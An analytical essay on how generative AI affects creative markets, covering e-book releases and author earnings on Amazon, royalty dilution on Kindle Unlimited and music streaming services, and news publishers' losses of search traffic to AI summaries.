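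Buyers then fall into three segments. Those who care least about quality buy nothing, those who care moderately buy AI work, and those who care most buy human work. Zhang and Zhang divide creators in the same way: the least skilled leave, the next group adopts AI, and the most skilled continue by hand. This division doesn't work for creators, because profit from AI doesn't depend on skill in their model. If AI is profitable for a middling creator, it is also profitable for the least skilled, who would adopt it instead of leaving.

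Pollution doesn't affect the split between human and AI work, because buyers of either suffer the same penalty from it. It only reduces the number of people who buy anything. Zhang and Zhang argue that severe pollution could drive out the buyers who care most about quality, but those buyers gain most from a purchase and should be the last to leave.

They also simulated how the market might get there, using 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers over 200 rounds. The creators learn by trial and error whether to carry on, retrain, adopt AI or quit. Between rounds 40 and 60, almost all the human creators disappear, because their income falls immediately and retraining takes time. The number then recovers to nine, about 18% of the original. These survivors have become more creative and let their technical skills decline, while none of those who tried to beat AI on technique remain.

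### How far to trust the model

The barbell depends on an assumed ceiling on AI quality. The 0.65 is the AI's score for creative quality only. In the settings for the model's static version, which has no round-by-round simulation, AI scores 0.95 for technical quality and human work scores 0.70. A buyer who weighted the two equally would give AI 0.80 and human work 0.85, which leaves hardly any room for a premium. Readers already prefer some AI prose to human prose in blind tests, so a fixed ceiling well below human work looks doubtful, at least for short fiction. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* avoids the problem by letting AI quality exceed human quality.

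The partial recovery is also partly a result of how the simulation's settings were chosen. Zhang and Zhang used a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the best settings and varies them, to find settings under which some human creators survive. The search rewarded human survival and penalised settings that wiped everyone out before round 40. In the settings it chose, AI's creative skill improves by 0.010 per round, compared with 0.025 in the paper's baseline. The 18% is therefore not a forecast of how many creators will survive. The simulation also passed only four of six validation checks, according to a heading on the paper's chart.

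The prices and sales come from simulated consumers, and they are less favourable to human creators than the word "premium" suggests.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| Consumers who buy human work | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Price of AI work | None | 1.10 |
| Consumers who buy AI work | None | 35.4% |

Most buyers of AI work in this model bought nothing before. Total spending nearly doubles, but the premium tier survives by getting smaller and cheaper, and spending on human work falls by about 23%. Human work costs 1.00 to make in these settings, so profit on it falls by about a third.

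Zhang and Zhang report that the average price falls by 72.3%, but this is impossible given the prices in their table. Weighting those prices by the number of buyers gives an average of about 1.34, a fall of 42%. Even if every buyer switched to AI work at 1.10, the fall would be only 53%.

AI work also sells for far more than the 0.05 it costs to make, although the paper describes its price as near marginal cost. Buyers in the model choose between AI and human work by comparing the difference in quality with the difference in price, which is 0.90 here. If competition among AI sellers drove their price down to 0.05, human creators in the premium tier would have to charge 0.95 to keep the same customers. Their work costs 1.00 to make, so they would have to give up some customers or lose money on each sale.

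## Books and music: more works sharing the same money

In Zhang and Zhang's model, people pay for each work they choose. Spotify and Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription, instead pay creators from a shared pool, so a writer or musician can lose income to AI works even if nobody prefers them.

### How dilution works

Suppose a subscription service shares $1,000 a month among 100 books that people read equally, so each earns $10. The service then adds 100 AI books, and people read each of them a quarter as much as an original. If an original counts as one unit of reading, the total is now 125 units. Each original earns $1,000 ÷ 125, or $8, and each AI book earns $2. The originals have lost a fifth of their income, though no reader prefers the AI books.

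The originals drop to $8 whether readers added the AI books to their usual reading or gave up some of the originals for them. In the first case, the originals have as many readers as before, while in the second they lose a fifth of their reading. In a bookshop that sells single copies, by contrast, extra purchases of AI books would not reduce the other authors' income.

In general, if a pool of *P* dollars pays *n* originals, and *m* newcomers arrive, each read *a* times as much as an original, then each original earns *P* / (*n* + *am*). The originals lose a fraction *am* / (*n* + *am*) of their income, which is the newcomers' share of all reading, or 20% in the example. A million AI books that nobody opens would take nothing from the pool, though they might make other books harder to find. The originals would also keep their $10 if the newcomers attracted enough new subscribers to enlarge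 the pool by *am* / *n*, or 25% in the example.

Average earnings per book exaggerate the harm to human authors. In the example, the average falls from $10 to $5 because half the books now earn $2, but the original books still earn $8, only a fifth less than before. To find out how much income human authors have lost to AI, researchers have to count human-written books separately.

### Three times as many e-books

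In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) counted new English-language e-books on Amazon, using the totals its search page gives for each category and month. They found about ten million releases between 2020 and 2025. Monthly releases held steady at about 100,000 until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025.

To estimate how many of these books contained AI text, they drew a random sample of about 331,000 and ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of them through Pangram, an AI detector. It found almost no AI text in books from before 2023. The figures in the table are its yearly results applied to all new e-books.

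| Year | New e-books | With detected AI | Without detected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.3 million | Almost none | 1.3 million |
| 2023 | 1.8 million | 0.4 million | 1.4 million |
| 2024 | 1.8 million | 0.6 million | 1.2 million |
| 2025 | 3.1 million | 1.6 million | 1.5 million |

Nearly all the growth therefore came from books with AI text, and it was strongest in practical nonfiction. The busiest month for new travel books in 2025 had nine times as many releases as the busiest month of 2022. Travel also had the highest share of AI books, so human-written travel guides now have a lot of competition. Education and teaching hardly changed.

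Authors who were already publishing before 2023 have released more books since 2024. The newest version of the study, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), also finds that their output without AI stayed stable. Illustrators on Pixiv and the stock-image site, by contrast, cut back. One reason for the difference may be that established writers can use AI themselves. In a separate sample from eight narrow subjects, about 10% of the books that established authors published after 2022 contained AI text, whereas hardly any established illustrators on Pixiv took up AI.

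### Worse on average, better in the middle

Most AI books have few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel measured use by the number of ratings a book had received, which tracks sales fairly well. AI books had about six ratings each, while human books had more than 80. Human books were older on average and had more time to collect ratings, but among books of the same category and month, those with AI text still got about 61% fewer.

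Most of that gap comes from who uses AI. In the eight subjects, where the researchers could follow individual authors, AI books from 2025 received about 78% fewer ratings than human ones. Between AI and non-AI books by the same author, the difference was only about 29%. Newcomers and previously unsuccessful authors are the most likely to use AI, and their books would probably have attracted few readers anyway. The overall gap is also narrowing, from about 89% in 2023.

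An influx of mostly weak books can improve readers' choice. Suppose 1,000 books a month used to come out in a category, of which 100 were good. Now 3,000 come out, of which 150 are good. The average book is worse, since only one in 20 is good instead of one in ten, but the 120th-best book used to be bad and is now good.

Reimers and Waldfogel ranked Amazon's books within each category and month, then checked whether books at a given rank did better where releases had grown faster. They found no reliable change for the top 200, a cutoff they had put at 100 in January. Further down, books clearly did better, and beyond rank 600 a doubling of releases went with more than twice as many ratings for the book at a given rank. AI has evidently produced many moderately popular books without making the bestsellers any better.

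### What readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated consumer surplus, which is the value readers get from books beyond what they pay for them. Their estimate has shrunk since the first version. In January 2026, they calculated that AI could eventually raise the surplus by "a quarter to a half". The research organisation NBER, which publishes their paper, gave a figure of about 5% in its summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), or 10% if releases continued at their peak rate. In the full revision of May 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel put the gain at 0.4% for 2023, 3.3% for 2024 and 7.2% for 2025. In the abstract of the newest version, they conclude that AI raised the surplus "only modestly".

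The main reason is that the comparison changed. In January the researchers had no AI detection, so they attributed all the differences between books from before and after ChatGPT to AI and projected those differences into the long run. That credited AI with extra books that people had written themselves. In May they could identify the AI books, so they compared all of a year's new e-books with only the ones that contained no AI text. This measures what the AI books added that year, which was little because few people read most of them.

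The result also depends on how similar readers find the books. The researchers used a nested logit, a standard model of how people choose between products, in which a number σ between 0 and 1 measures similarity. If all books were equally appealing, the term that determines the surplus would grow with the number of books raised to the power 1 − σ. Tripling the number of books would then multiply that term by 3 at σ = 0, by about 1.8 at 0.443, the researchers' main value, and by only 1.3 at 0.75. Their estimate for 2025 drops from 7.2% to 3.2% with σ at 0.75 and rises to 9.8% with σ at 0.25.

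Even the 7.2% gain covers only the value of that year's new e-books. It leaves out older books, which compete for the same reading time.

### What novelists earned

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses daily Amazon sales from one of the five biggest publishers to measure the effect on authors. The sample was 14,419 novels and other genre fiction, almost all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026. Three of the four researchers had also run the experiment in which readers compared imitations of famous authors. They used Pangram to check the full text of every book for AI writing. The books included no notice of whether they contained AI text.

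| AI text detected | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Revenue per book, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 115% |
| Up to 25% of the book | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 95% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 57% |

A book with a lot of AI text earned about half as much as one with none. This comparison covers pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale, averaged over the whole study period. AI books have gained ground since 2023, and by the second quarter of 2026, those with more than 25% AI text made up about 20% of sales in the sample. The most successful one brought in $643,000 from about 80,000 copies in its first year, and eight titles under one pen name brought in $1.7 million. Both sums are before Amazon's commission.

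The study's largest growth figures are its least reliable, because the sample contains no books from before 2023 and the catalogue therefore starts almost empty. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of books in the catalogue grew 38-fold and the number selling in a quarter grew 19-fold, but quarterly revenue grew only about 9-fold. If authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue would still have grown 13-fold over those 13 quarters. The growth in releases was closer to threefold, which matches what Reimers and Waldfogel found across Amazon.

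The same flaw affects revenue. Earnings per selling book would have fallen even without AI, because every book in the sample was brand new in early 2023, and by 2026 many were one to three years old and selling the odd copy. This ageing would explain at least part of the fall of more than half that dividing 9 by 19 suggests.

Comparing launch periods is fairer because every book gets the same 90 days. From 2023 to 2025, launch revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres. For books with no AI text it fell in seven of eight, so the decline isn't just due to poorly selling AI books lowering the average. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where launch revenue per selling book with no AI text rose 35%. AI reached that genre latest and least, which Chakrabarty and colleagues take as a sign that AI caused the losses elsewhere.

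This is reasonable evidence of dilution, but not proof, because a fashion for fantasy would produce the same pattern. Earnings per book also rose in 2024 before they fell, although AI's share of new books was already growing, so something besides AI affects these figures. The losses may also be larger than they look. If weaker authors are the most likely to take up AI, as Reimers and Waldfogel found, their switch to AI should have raised average earnings for books without AI text, but that average fell anyway.

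Reimers and Waldfogel found that human-written books from 2025 attracted about as many ratings as earlier ones, after adjusting for age, but Chakrabarty and colleagues found that human-written novels earned less. The results may differ because the first study covers all 30 of Amazon's categories, while the second covers only popular fiction, where readers go through many similar books and a new one may be an easy substitute. Ratings also don't reflect price, so authors could keep their readers and still earn less.

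### The Kindle Unlimited contrast

If pooled revenue makes dilution worse, human authors should do worse in genres that rely on subscriptions. Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked genres by how many of their books were in Kindle Unlimited and compared the top genres with the bottom ones. Human books had a larger share of revenue than AI books in both groups, but their lead was 8.4 percentage points smaller in the top genres. Their lead in copies sold was 8.5 points smaller.

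Subscribers can try an unknown book at no extra cost, so they have little reason to avoid one that might be bad. This would help AI books even if authors were paid a fixed sum per reader. The sales data also don't separate borrowing from buying, and they cover only eight genres, so leaving out the middle ones puts just a few on each side of the comparison. The result is consistent with a shared pool, but it doesn't show that the pool is the cause.

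### How far to trust the detector

Both studies rely on Pangram to detect AI text, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that its accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. In the company's own tests, version 3.3 wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI ones. Disguised AI text is harder to detect, and in the imitation experiment an older version missed almost all the passages by specially trained models. Skilled users of AI may therefore be in the "no AI" group. If their books sell badly, the studies overstate the loss to human authors, and if they sell well, the studies understate it.

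Chakrabarty and colleagues put a book in the light-AI group if Pangram flagged a single passage, which means even a tiny error rate adds up over a whole novel. If a novel has 200 passages and the detector has an independent 0.04% chance of wrongly flagging each one, about 8% of entirely human-written novels will have at least one flag, so the light-AI group may include many authors who never used AI. The group with more than 25% flagged text is much less likely to include them, since a human author would need dozens of false flags.

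The 25% cut-off is arbitrary, but AI books also have a smaller share of revenue than of titles at other cut-offs. At 10%, they are 24.9% of titles and 15.2% of revenue. At 50%, they are 15.0% of titles and 7.1% of revenue. Like metadata, the score can't show how a writer used AI at any cut-off.

Reimers and Waldfogel scanned only the first 1,000 words of each book, so a book with a human first chapter and the rest written by AI counts as human. They have one check that doesn't need a detector. If all the growth in releases since 2022 came from AI, AI's share of new books would be close to the share Pangram found.

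### Dilution in court

Market dilution has become an argument in copyright cases, most prominently *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), in which authors sued Meta for training AI on their books. American courts deciding whether copying was fair use consider its effect on the market for the original. Judge Chhabria thought that a flood of competing AI books could decide such a case, but the authors had offered no evidence of such a flood, and Meta won. The US Copyright Office has also endorsed the theory.

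Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, present their results as the kind of evidence the judge lacked. But competition alone doesn't infringe copyright, so a court would have to connect the lost sales to Meta's copying of the books for training. The sales data can't establish that connection, because an AI novel may take readers from a novelist whose books were never in the training data and whose lost sales would not count.

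### AI songs on streaming services

AI's share of new works has grown even faster in music than in books, but its share of the audience is still tiny. The best figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that began counting AI uploads in January 2025. AI tracks made up about 10% of daily uploads that month and 18% by April, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). Music Business Worldwide's database entry *Deezer* gives 39%, or 60,000 tracks a day, for January 2026. The share passed 50% at its peak in June 2026, with about 90,000 AI tracks a day, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

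These figures imply about 94,000 human-made tracks a day in January and about 90,000 in June. People therefore seem to be uploading nearly as much of their own music as before, just as authors have kept writing books.

AI tracks get only 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those plays in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% across all music. Royalties are pooled, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains, so fake plays earn money that would otherwise go to real artists. If a service pays out $10 million for 2.5 billion plays, each play earns 0.4 cents. Someone who uploads 10,000 tracks and has bots play each one 1,000 times would then collect about $40,000. Spreading the plays across many tracks makes them harder to notice, and AI can produce those tracks for very little money.

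Deezer removes the plays it identifies as fraudulent before it divides the money. If AI tracks get 3% of plays and 85% of those are fake, genuine plays of AI music are about 0.45% of the total. A musician who would otherwise earn $10,000 a year from Deezer would lose about $50 to AI music. If Deezer paid for the fake plays too, the loss would be about $300.

That doesn't show that listeners dislike AI music, because Deezer keeps it out of recommendations and editorial playlists. In a 2025 survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of 9,000 people couldn't pick out the human-made track from two AI ones. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who switched to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. But one track in a playlist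 of hundreds hardly shows a taste for AI music, and Deezer has an interest in making rival services look careless.

### Changes to the rules

Streaming services have mostly responded by making AI music harder to find instead of refusing to pay for it. By August 2026, Deezer had taken more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). It also plans to let users remove AI music from their search results by the end of the year.

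In August 2026, Spotify announced that it would label fully AI-generated artists as "AI Personas" and stop recommending them (Stereogum, *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations*, 2026). By October it had removed 50 million tracks from recommendations and deleted another 75 million, according to Houghton's *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (2026). Venable describes the 75 million as spam, so some may be junk that people made without AI. Neither number measures how often people played these tracks.

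Tidal, a smaller service, has gone further with a June 2026 policy that refuses royalties to AI music, according to Boisvert (2026), *By Refusing to Pay Royalties to AI Music*. In the example of the $1,000 pool, this rule would return every original to $10, however much people read the newcomers. Deezer still pays for genuine plays of AI tracks, and said in its October announcement that any decision to stop would need careful thought.

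A detector's mistakes cost musicians more when a service refuses to pay for the tracks it flags. Deezer says that its tool wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. With 90,000 human uploads a day, that could still mean up to nine a day, or about 3,300 a year. A track wrongly dropped from recommendations loses some listeners, but under Tidal's rule it would earn nothing.

Deezer has also begun deleting AI tracks that nobody has played for six months. This tidies the catalogue but doesn't raise anyone's pay, because unplayed tracks earn no royalties from the shared pool.

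### A fuller middle that pays less

The quality middle of the book market has filled up since 2022, the opposite of what the barbell claim predicts for works. The example with free AI had a gap just above the AI's quality because every AI work in it had the same quality and was free. On Amazon, AI books range from unread to bestselling and cost about $8 on average. Human writers have also stayed in the middle. Many self-published authors have other jobs and may keep writing for less money than a publisher would need to stay in business.

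Meanwhile, earnings per title have fallen, at least in popular fiction, so the claim could still be right about authors with middling earnings. But an author's total income doesn't necessarily fall with income per book, because authors can publish more books. Of the 385 authors in Chakrabarty and colleagues' data who kept publishing books with a lot of AI text, 287 raised their monthly output. Authors who write every sentence themselves may not be able to publish more.

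Authors at the top look safer. Human-written books make up 73% of the bestselling 5% in the fiction sample, compared with 63% of the whole sample, and in Reimers and Waldfogel's data the surge in releases left the top 200 in each category unchanged. But neither study totals each author's yearly earnings across all their books, so they can't show whether middling authors have lost more than beginners. If everyone below the top loses about equally, books will look more like a superstar market with a very long tail than a barbell.

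## News publishers, search traffic and subscriptions

News publishers can lose income when readers get the facts from an AI answer without opening any article, whereas novelists in a subscription pool lose it when readers open other people's books. If Fang is right about the newsrooms in the middle, mid-sized publishers should be losing more than the largest and smallest ones.

### What a lost visit costs

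In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries that its AI writes from several web pages and puts above the ordinary results. A commuter who used to click on the local paper's article to check whether a rail strike was going ahead can now find out from the summary.

Publishers can lose visits even from people who never ask AI about the news. According to the Reuters Institute, only a small minority of people ask chatbots about news, but many of the other questions people ask them, from travel tips to the background to world events, are starting to replace Google searches that might have led to a publisher's site.

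A search visit is worth more to a news publisher than the advertising revenue it brings in, because some visitors subscribe. A hypothetical regional paper gets a million visits a month from search and earns $10 in advertising per 1,000 visits, or $10,000. One search visitor in 5,000 subscribes and pays $8 a month for an average of 20 months, or $160 in total. The month's 200 new subscribers are therefore worth $32,000, about three times the advertising revenue. If search visits fall by 40%, the paper loses $4,000 a month in advertising and 80 new subscribers, who would eventually have paid a total of $12,800.

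Advertising revenue falls as soon as search visits do, but subscription revenue falls over years. Say the paper also gains 200 subscribers a month from other sources, for a total of 400, and loses 5% of its subscribers each month. Its subscriber count then holds steady at 8,000. When search visits fall, only 320 people join each month. The paper still has about 7,265 subscribers a year later, a drop of 9%, and eventually settles at 6,400, a drop of 20%. A publisher whose subscriber numbers looked healthy in late 2026 may therefore still have most of its losses ahead.

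People who are satisfied with a two-line AI answer were probably never going to subscribe. If the visitors who still click are the ones who want the whole story, a newspaper could lose 40% of its search visits but far fewer than 40% of its new subscribers.

### How far search traffic has fallen

The Reuters Institute's 2026 report combined a survey of 280 media leaders in 51 countries with data from Chartbeat, whose software measures readership for publishers. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* gives the main results. Across more than 2,500 news sites, visits from Google search fell 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, and visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles in Google's phone apps, fell 21%. The media leaders expected visits from search engines to fall a further 43% over three years, or about 17% a year.

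Search traffic has fallen much faster than the media leaders expected. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports Chartbeat figures for hundreds of publishers, whose visits from Google search fell 40% from July 2025 to July 2026, twice as steep a fall as the year before. At that pace, the fall that the media leaders expected over three years would take about 13 months. However, some of the 40% fall happened before they made their forecast, and the forecast and the Chartbeat figures cover different sets of publishers.

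Part of the 33% drop is probably a return to normal, because it is measured from November 2024, the month of an American presidential election, when people search for news far more than usual. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that search visits in the same data were only 21% lower than in May 2023. If both figures are right, search visits rose by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024 before dropping. The comparison between July 2025 and July 2026 doesn't start from an election, which makes it better evidence of a lasting decline.

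Not all the data point the same way. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) describes an analysis of 565 American and British news sites which found that Google's contribution to their traffic had been stable for years. Google had been making the same argument. But the analysis measured Google's share of traffic, which can hold steady while total traffic falls. If a site's visits fall from 100 to 75 and its visits from Google fall from 40 to 30, Google's share is 40% both times.

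The analysis also counted Discover together with search, which hides a shift from search to Discover. According to PPC Land, the analytics company NewzDash found that Google's ordinary web search supplied 51% of referrals to news publishers in 2023 and 27% by the last quarter of 2025. Publishers can depend less on Discover, where Google chooses what to show, than on people searching for subjects they cover.

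AI services send very few readers to publishers. In Chartbeat data from early 2026, referrals from ChatGPT had tripled in a year but were still under 1% of publishers' traffic, while page views from Google search had fallen 34%, according to Search Engine Land's *Small publisher search traffic fell 60% over two years*. With a 34% fall, a site that used to get 30% of its page views from search would lose about 10% of its total, at least ten times what ChatGPT supplies.

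Readers have also become less likely to follow the links that AI services do provide. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* reports a six-fold fall in click-through rates from AI systems by the end of 2025. By then, publishers with licensing deals had lost almost all of their large early advantage in clicks.

### Clicks when a summary appears

The most direct evidence that AI is reducing search traffic comes from comparing searches with and without an AI summary. PPC Land cites data from Ahrefs, a maker of search-marketing software, showing that an AI Overview reduces clicks on the top result by 58%. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told Britain's competition authority that click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). The 58% figure is the better guide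 to a typical search, because 89% is a worst case and DMG Media was asking the regulator to act.

These effects apply only where a summary appears. About a third of Google searches produced one in October 2025, according to Semrush data in Digiday's *Dow Jones, Business Insider and other publishers on AI-driven search*. If a third of searches lose 58% of their clicks, total clicks fall by about 19%, well short of the 33% fall that Chartbeat measured. The effect during the year Chartbeat measured should be smaller still, because some summaries were already appearing when it began.

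The gap has two possible explanations. Summaries may appear more often on the searches that used to send readers to publishers, such as questions with a factual answer. They would have to affect about 57% of those searches to explain a 33% fall, or 69% to explain the 40% fall by July 2026. Otherwise, something else is also reducing visits, such as people asking a chatbot instead of searching, changes in how Google ranks sites, or less interest in the news.

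Election Day in November 2026 was close to an experiment, because Google showed live results and links to top stories instead of AI Overviews. *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that the click-through rate rose from 2.6% to 6.3%. If the eightfold rise in clicks and the click-through rates cover the same searches, the higher rate accounts for a 2.4-fold rise, and publishers' links must also have appeared in search results about 3.3 times as often.

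The 2.4-fold rise is close to what Ahrefs' figure implies, since removing a 58% loss would multiply clicks by 2.4. But some of the increase would have happened even with the summaries left in, because people searching on election night want running coverage that no summary could give them, and Google also gave news links a more prominent place. Such days are also too rare to sustain publishers.

### Which publishers lost most

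Chartbeat sorted its sites by size, which allows a rough test of whether the middle of the market loses the most. The figures below are the changes in visits from search engines over two years, from Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026).

| Size of site | Page views a day | Change in search visits over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Over 100,000 | −22% |
| Medium | 10,000 to 100,000 | −47% |
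| Small | 1,000 to 10,000 | −60% |

Medium-sized sites lost much of their search traffic, but small ones lost proportionally more, so search traffic looks more like a superstar market than a barbell. If large sites started with 70% of all search visits, medium ones with 20% and small ones with 10%, these falls would change the shares to about 79%, 15% and 6%. Total search visits would fall by almost a third.

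The contrast between small and large sites may be exaggerated. If Chartbeat sorted the sites by their size at the end of the two years, a site that fell from 12,000 page views a day to 8,000 would count as small, and its loss would make small sites look worse. Sites that grew enough to count as large would make large sites look better.

Page views are also a poor guide to a publisher's income. PPC Land lists about 940 million visits to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023 and nearly seven billion to CNN, but the *Journal* charges for most of its articles, so each visit can be worth much more. A trade newsletter with 5,000 page views a day might have a few hundred corporate subscribers and no need for search traffic. Grouping publishers by how they earn their money is therefore a better way to test the forecast for firms than grouping them by page views.

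**Large subscription brands.** Condé Nast, which owns *Vogue* and the *New Yorker*, used to get most of its visits from search and now gets 25% of them that way. If its other visits had stayed the same, its search visits must have fallen by at least two-thirds. PPC Land's *Small publishers lost 60% of search traffic as AI reshapes the web* reports that the company's revenue still rose in 2025, thanks to subscriptions, events and licensing. Across the industry, visits from readers who type in a web address or use a bookmark are also replacing some of the lost search visits. This favours publishers with names people remember, such as the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times*, both of which Fang puts at the premium end.

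**Publishers that live on search and advertising.** Ziff Davis, an American company known for technology and gaming sites, reported that its unpaid visits from Google had fallen about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). That is close to Chartbeat's 40%, although Ziff Davis is a large company. Most major British news publishers also became less visible in Google's results during 2026 (Owen, 2026, *Most major U.K. news publishers saw Google search visibility fall in 2026*). Size evidently doesn't protect a publisher whose readers arrive through Google with a question. Regional papers depend on Google in the same way and have smaller brands, so they are probably the most exposed, but the figures don't separate them from other mid-sized sites.

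**Small specialists and single writers.** Substack, which hosts newsletters by individual writers, gained visibility on Google while the big British publishers lost it, according to the search-data company Sistrix. Sistrix estimates how prominently a site appears in results, not how many visits it gets. Because Substack has thousands of newsletters on one site, its visibility could rise even if the typical writer gains nothing, either because there are more newsletters or because a few popular ones do well.

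Smaller publishers can also sell subscriptions. One reader who commented on *Beyond the Artifact* cited Mediapart, a French site known for political investigations. By that reader's account, more than 250,000 people subscribe every month, and most of them don't read the site, because they are paying for the investigations to happen. An AI summary of a Mediapart story can't replace what they are paying for. But few regional papers break national scandals, and it isn't clear how many such publishers one country's readers would support.

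News traffic was already concentrated before generative AI. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) lists 500 leading news sites, and 30 newspaper publishers had 70% of the list's traffic. The list covers a single period, so it can't show whether concentration is rising, but it does show how few publishers were in the middle of the market for attention rather than at the bottom.

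### Four positions for publishers

*Beyond the Artifact* responds to a scheme from FT Strategies' *The Future of Discovery*, a report to help publishers choose a business model now that AI answers questions directly. The scheme sorts publishers by whether they reach readers directly or through someone else's platform ("embedded distribution"), and by whether readers come for information or for entertainment and a sense of identity. The table also gives the main risk of each position, as Price (2026) explains it in *AI search is transforming discovery and media economics*.

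| Position | How it reaches readers | What they want | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niche specialist | Its own apps, newsletters and data products | Information | Fewer ways to find new readers as referrals dry up |
| Intelligence provider | Feeds and licences to other companies, including AI systems | Information | AI copies or summarises anything that isn't exclusive |
| Voice-led brand | Podcasts and newsletters built on a personality | Entertainment and identity | Fewer ways to find new readers |
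| Mass-reach publisher | Search engines, social networks and news aggregators | Entertainment and identity | Advertising income rises and falls with other companies' algorithms |

In *How AI can be a golden opportunity*, Levesque (2025), managing director of FT Strategies, recommends spreading a business across several positions. Levesque expects trusted brands that check and explain to keep readers who want reassurance. The *Financial Times* has a tool, Ask FT, that answers subscribers' questions from its archive.

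Fang objects that most publishers can't hold any of these positions for long with their current costs. The embedded positions pay so little per piece that only huge publishers can survive on them, and the direct ones have room for only a few. Suppose a million people each subscribe directly to two news titles at $100 a year apiece, and a decent newsroom costs $8 million a year. Their $200 million would support 25 newsrooms. If 60 publishers move to this end of the market, 35 of them must fail. If one famous brand takes half the money, only 12 others can survive.

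This arithmetic also shows how Fang could be wrong. If AI halved the cost of a newsroom to $4 million, the same readers could support 50 newsrooms. If AI made local government or medical research easier to follow, more people might pay, as Fang hopes. Neither change would help a publisher with nothing exclusive to offer. Following Levesque's advice to spread the business across several positions wouldn't help it either, because it would be weak in all of them.

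Fang's match between the scheme and the barbell is also loose. She puts the direct positions at the premium end and the embedded ones at the commodity end, but a podcast with a loyal audience can be free, and a company can charge a great deal to license a data feed. How a publisher reaches people is a poor guide to its prices, so publishers could move between these positions without the middle of the price range shrinking.

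FT Strategies' later *Resilient Content Businesses in the Age of AI* uses a different scheme, which scores publishers on how easily AI could reproduce their content and how firmly their users are tied to them. One category, the "Column", is a respected brand with distinctive content but no firm ties to its readers, and it can struggle to earn money once search stops sending them. Under this scheme, an excellent newspaper could fail because its readers always came through Google. The article also reports that AI with competent prompting and fact-checking can already reproduce much of what publishers make, and sometimes most of it. FT Strategies sells reviews of this problem, so it has a reason to find it widespread.

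### Publishers that blocked AI crawlers

Many publishers tried to protect themselves by refusing AI companies access. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which parts of the site to leave alone, though a crawler can ignore it. News publishers began listing AI crawlers in these files in mid-2023, starting with OpenAI's, and Zhao and Berman studied what happened to the publishers' traffic.

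The main sample is 30 newspaper publishers, 24 of which blocked an AI crawler. Because the publishers blocked in different weeks, Zhao and Berman could use difference-in-differences, as the studies of image sites did, to compare those that had blocked with those that hadn't yet or never did. Zhao and Berman ended the main analysis in May 2024 so that AI Overviews wouldn't distort it.

The answer was about 7% fewer visits in the first six weeks. Three separate sources of traffic data agree closely on the size.

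| Source | Estimated change | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb (all visits) | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush (all visits) | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore (American households' desktop browsing) | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

*(Percentages calculated from the paper's logarithms.)*

Blocking crawlers reduces visits by crawlers, but Comscore tracks people, so its similar figure suggests that human visits fell too. The Comscore estimate is also the least certain of the three, and another method put that loss at under 2%. The paper marks the SimilarWeb result as significant at the 1% level, though the range it gives implies a level closer to 3%.

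Zhao and Berman checked whether something other than blocking could explain the decline. Publishers that blocked had followed the same trend as the others beforehand, and a recent fall in traffic didn't predict which ones would block. When Zhao and Berman assigned made-up blocking dates at random, 50 times in each of three ways, they found no consistent decline after those dates. Of the 24 blockers, 19 changed nothing else in the file at the time, but a publisher can change its paywall or redesign its homepage without touching that file, so this check can't rule out every other cause.

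The explanation is less convincing than the checks. Zhao and Berman think chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people remembered to visit them. But blocking a crawler that collects training data can't change what an existing model has learned. Within six weeks, only blocking crawlers that fetch pages live could make a difference, and few people were getting news from chatbots in 2023. More recent evidence also suggests blocking may not hide a publisher. PPC Land reports a 2026 study by the marketing company BuzzStream in which 70.6% of leading news sites that blocked ChatGPT's live crawler still appeared among the sources that AI systems cited.

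An early version of the paper estimated the loss at 23%, which shows how much the result depends on method. PPC Land attributes the change to a switch from monthly to weekly visits and to an updated method. The switch alone can't explain it, since a site that loses 7% of its visits every week also loses 7% over a month. The new estimate is better supported, but it could change again, since it fell by two-thirds between versions.

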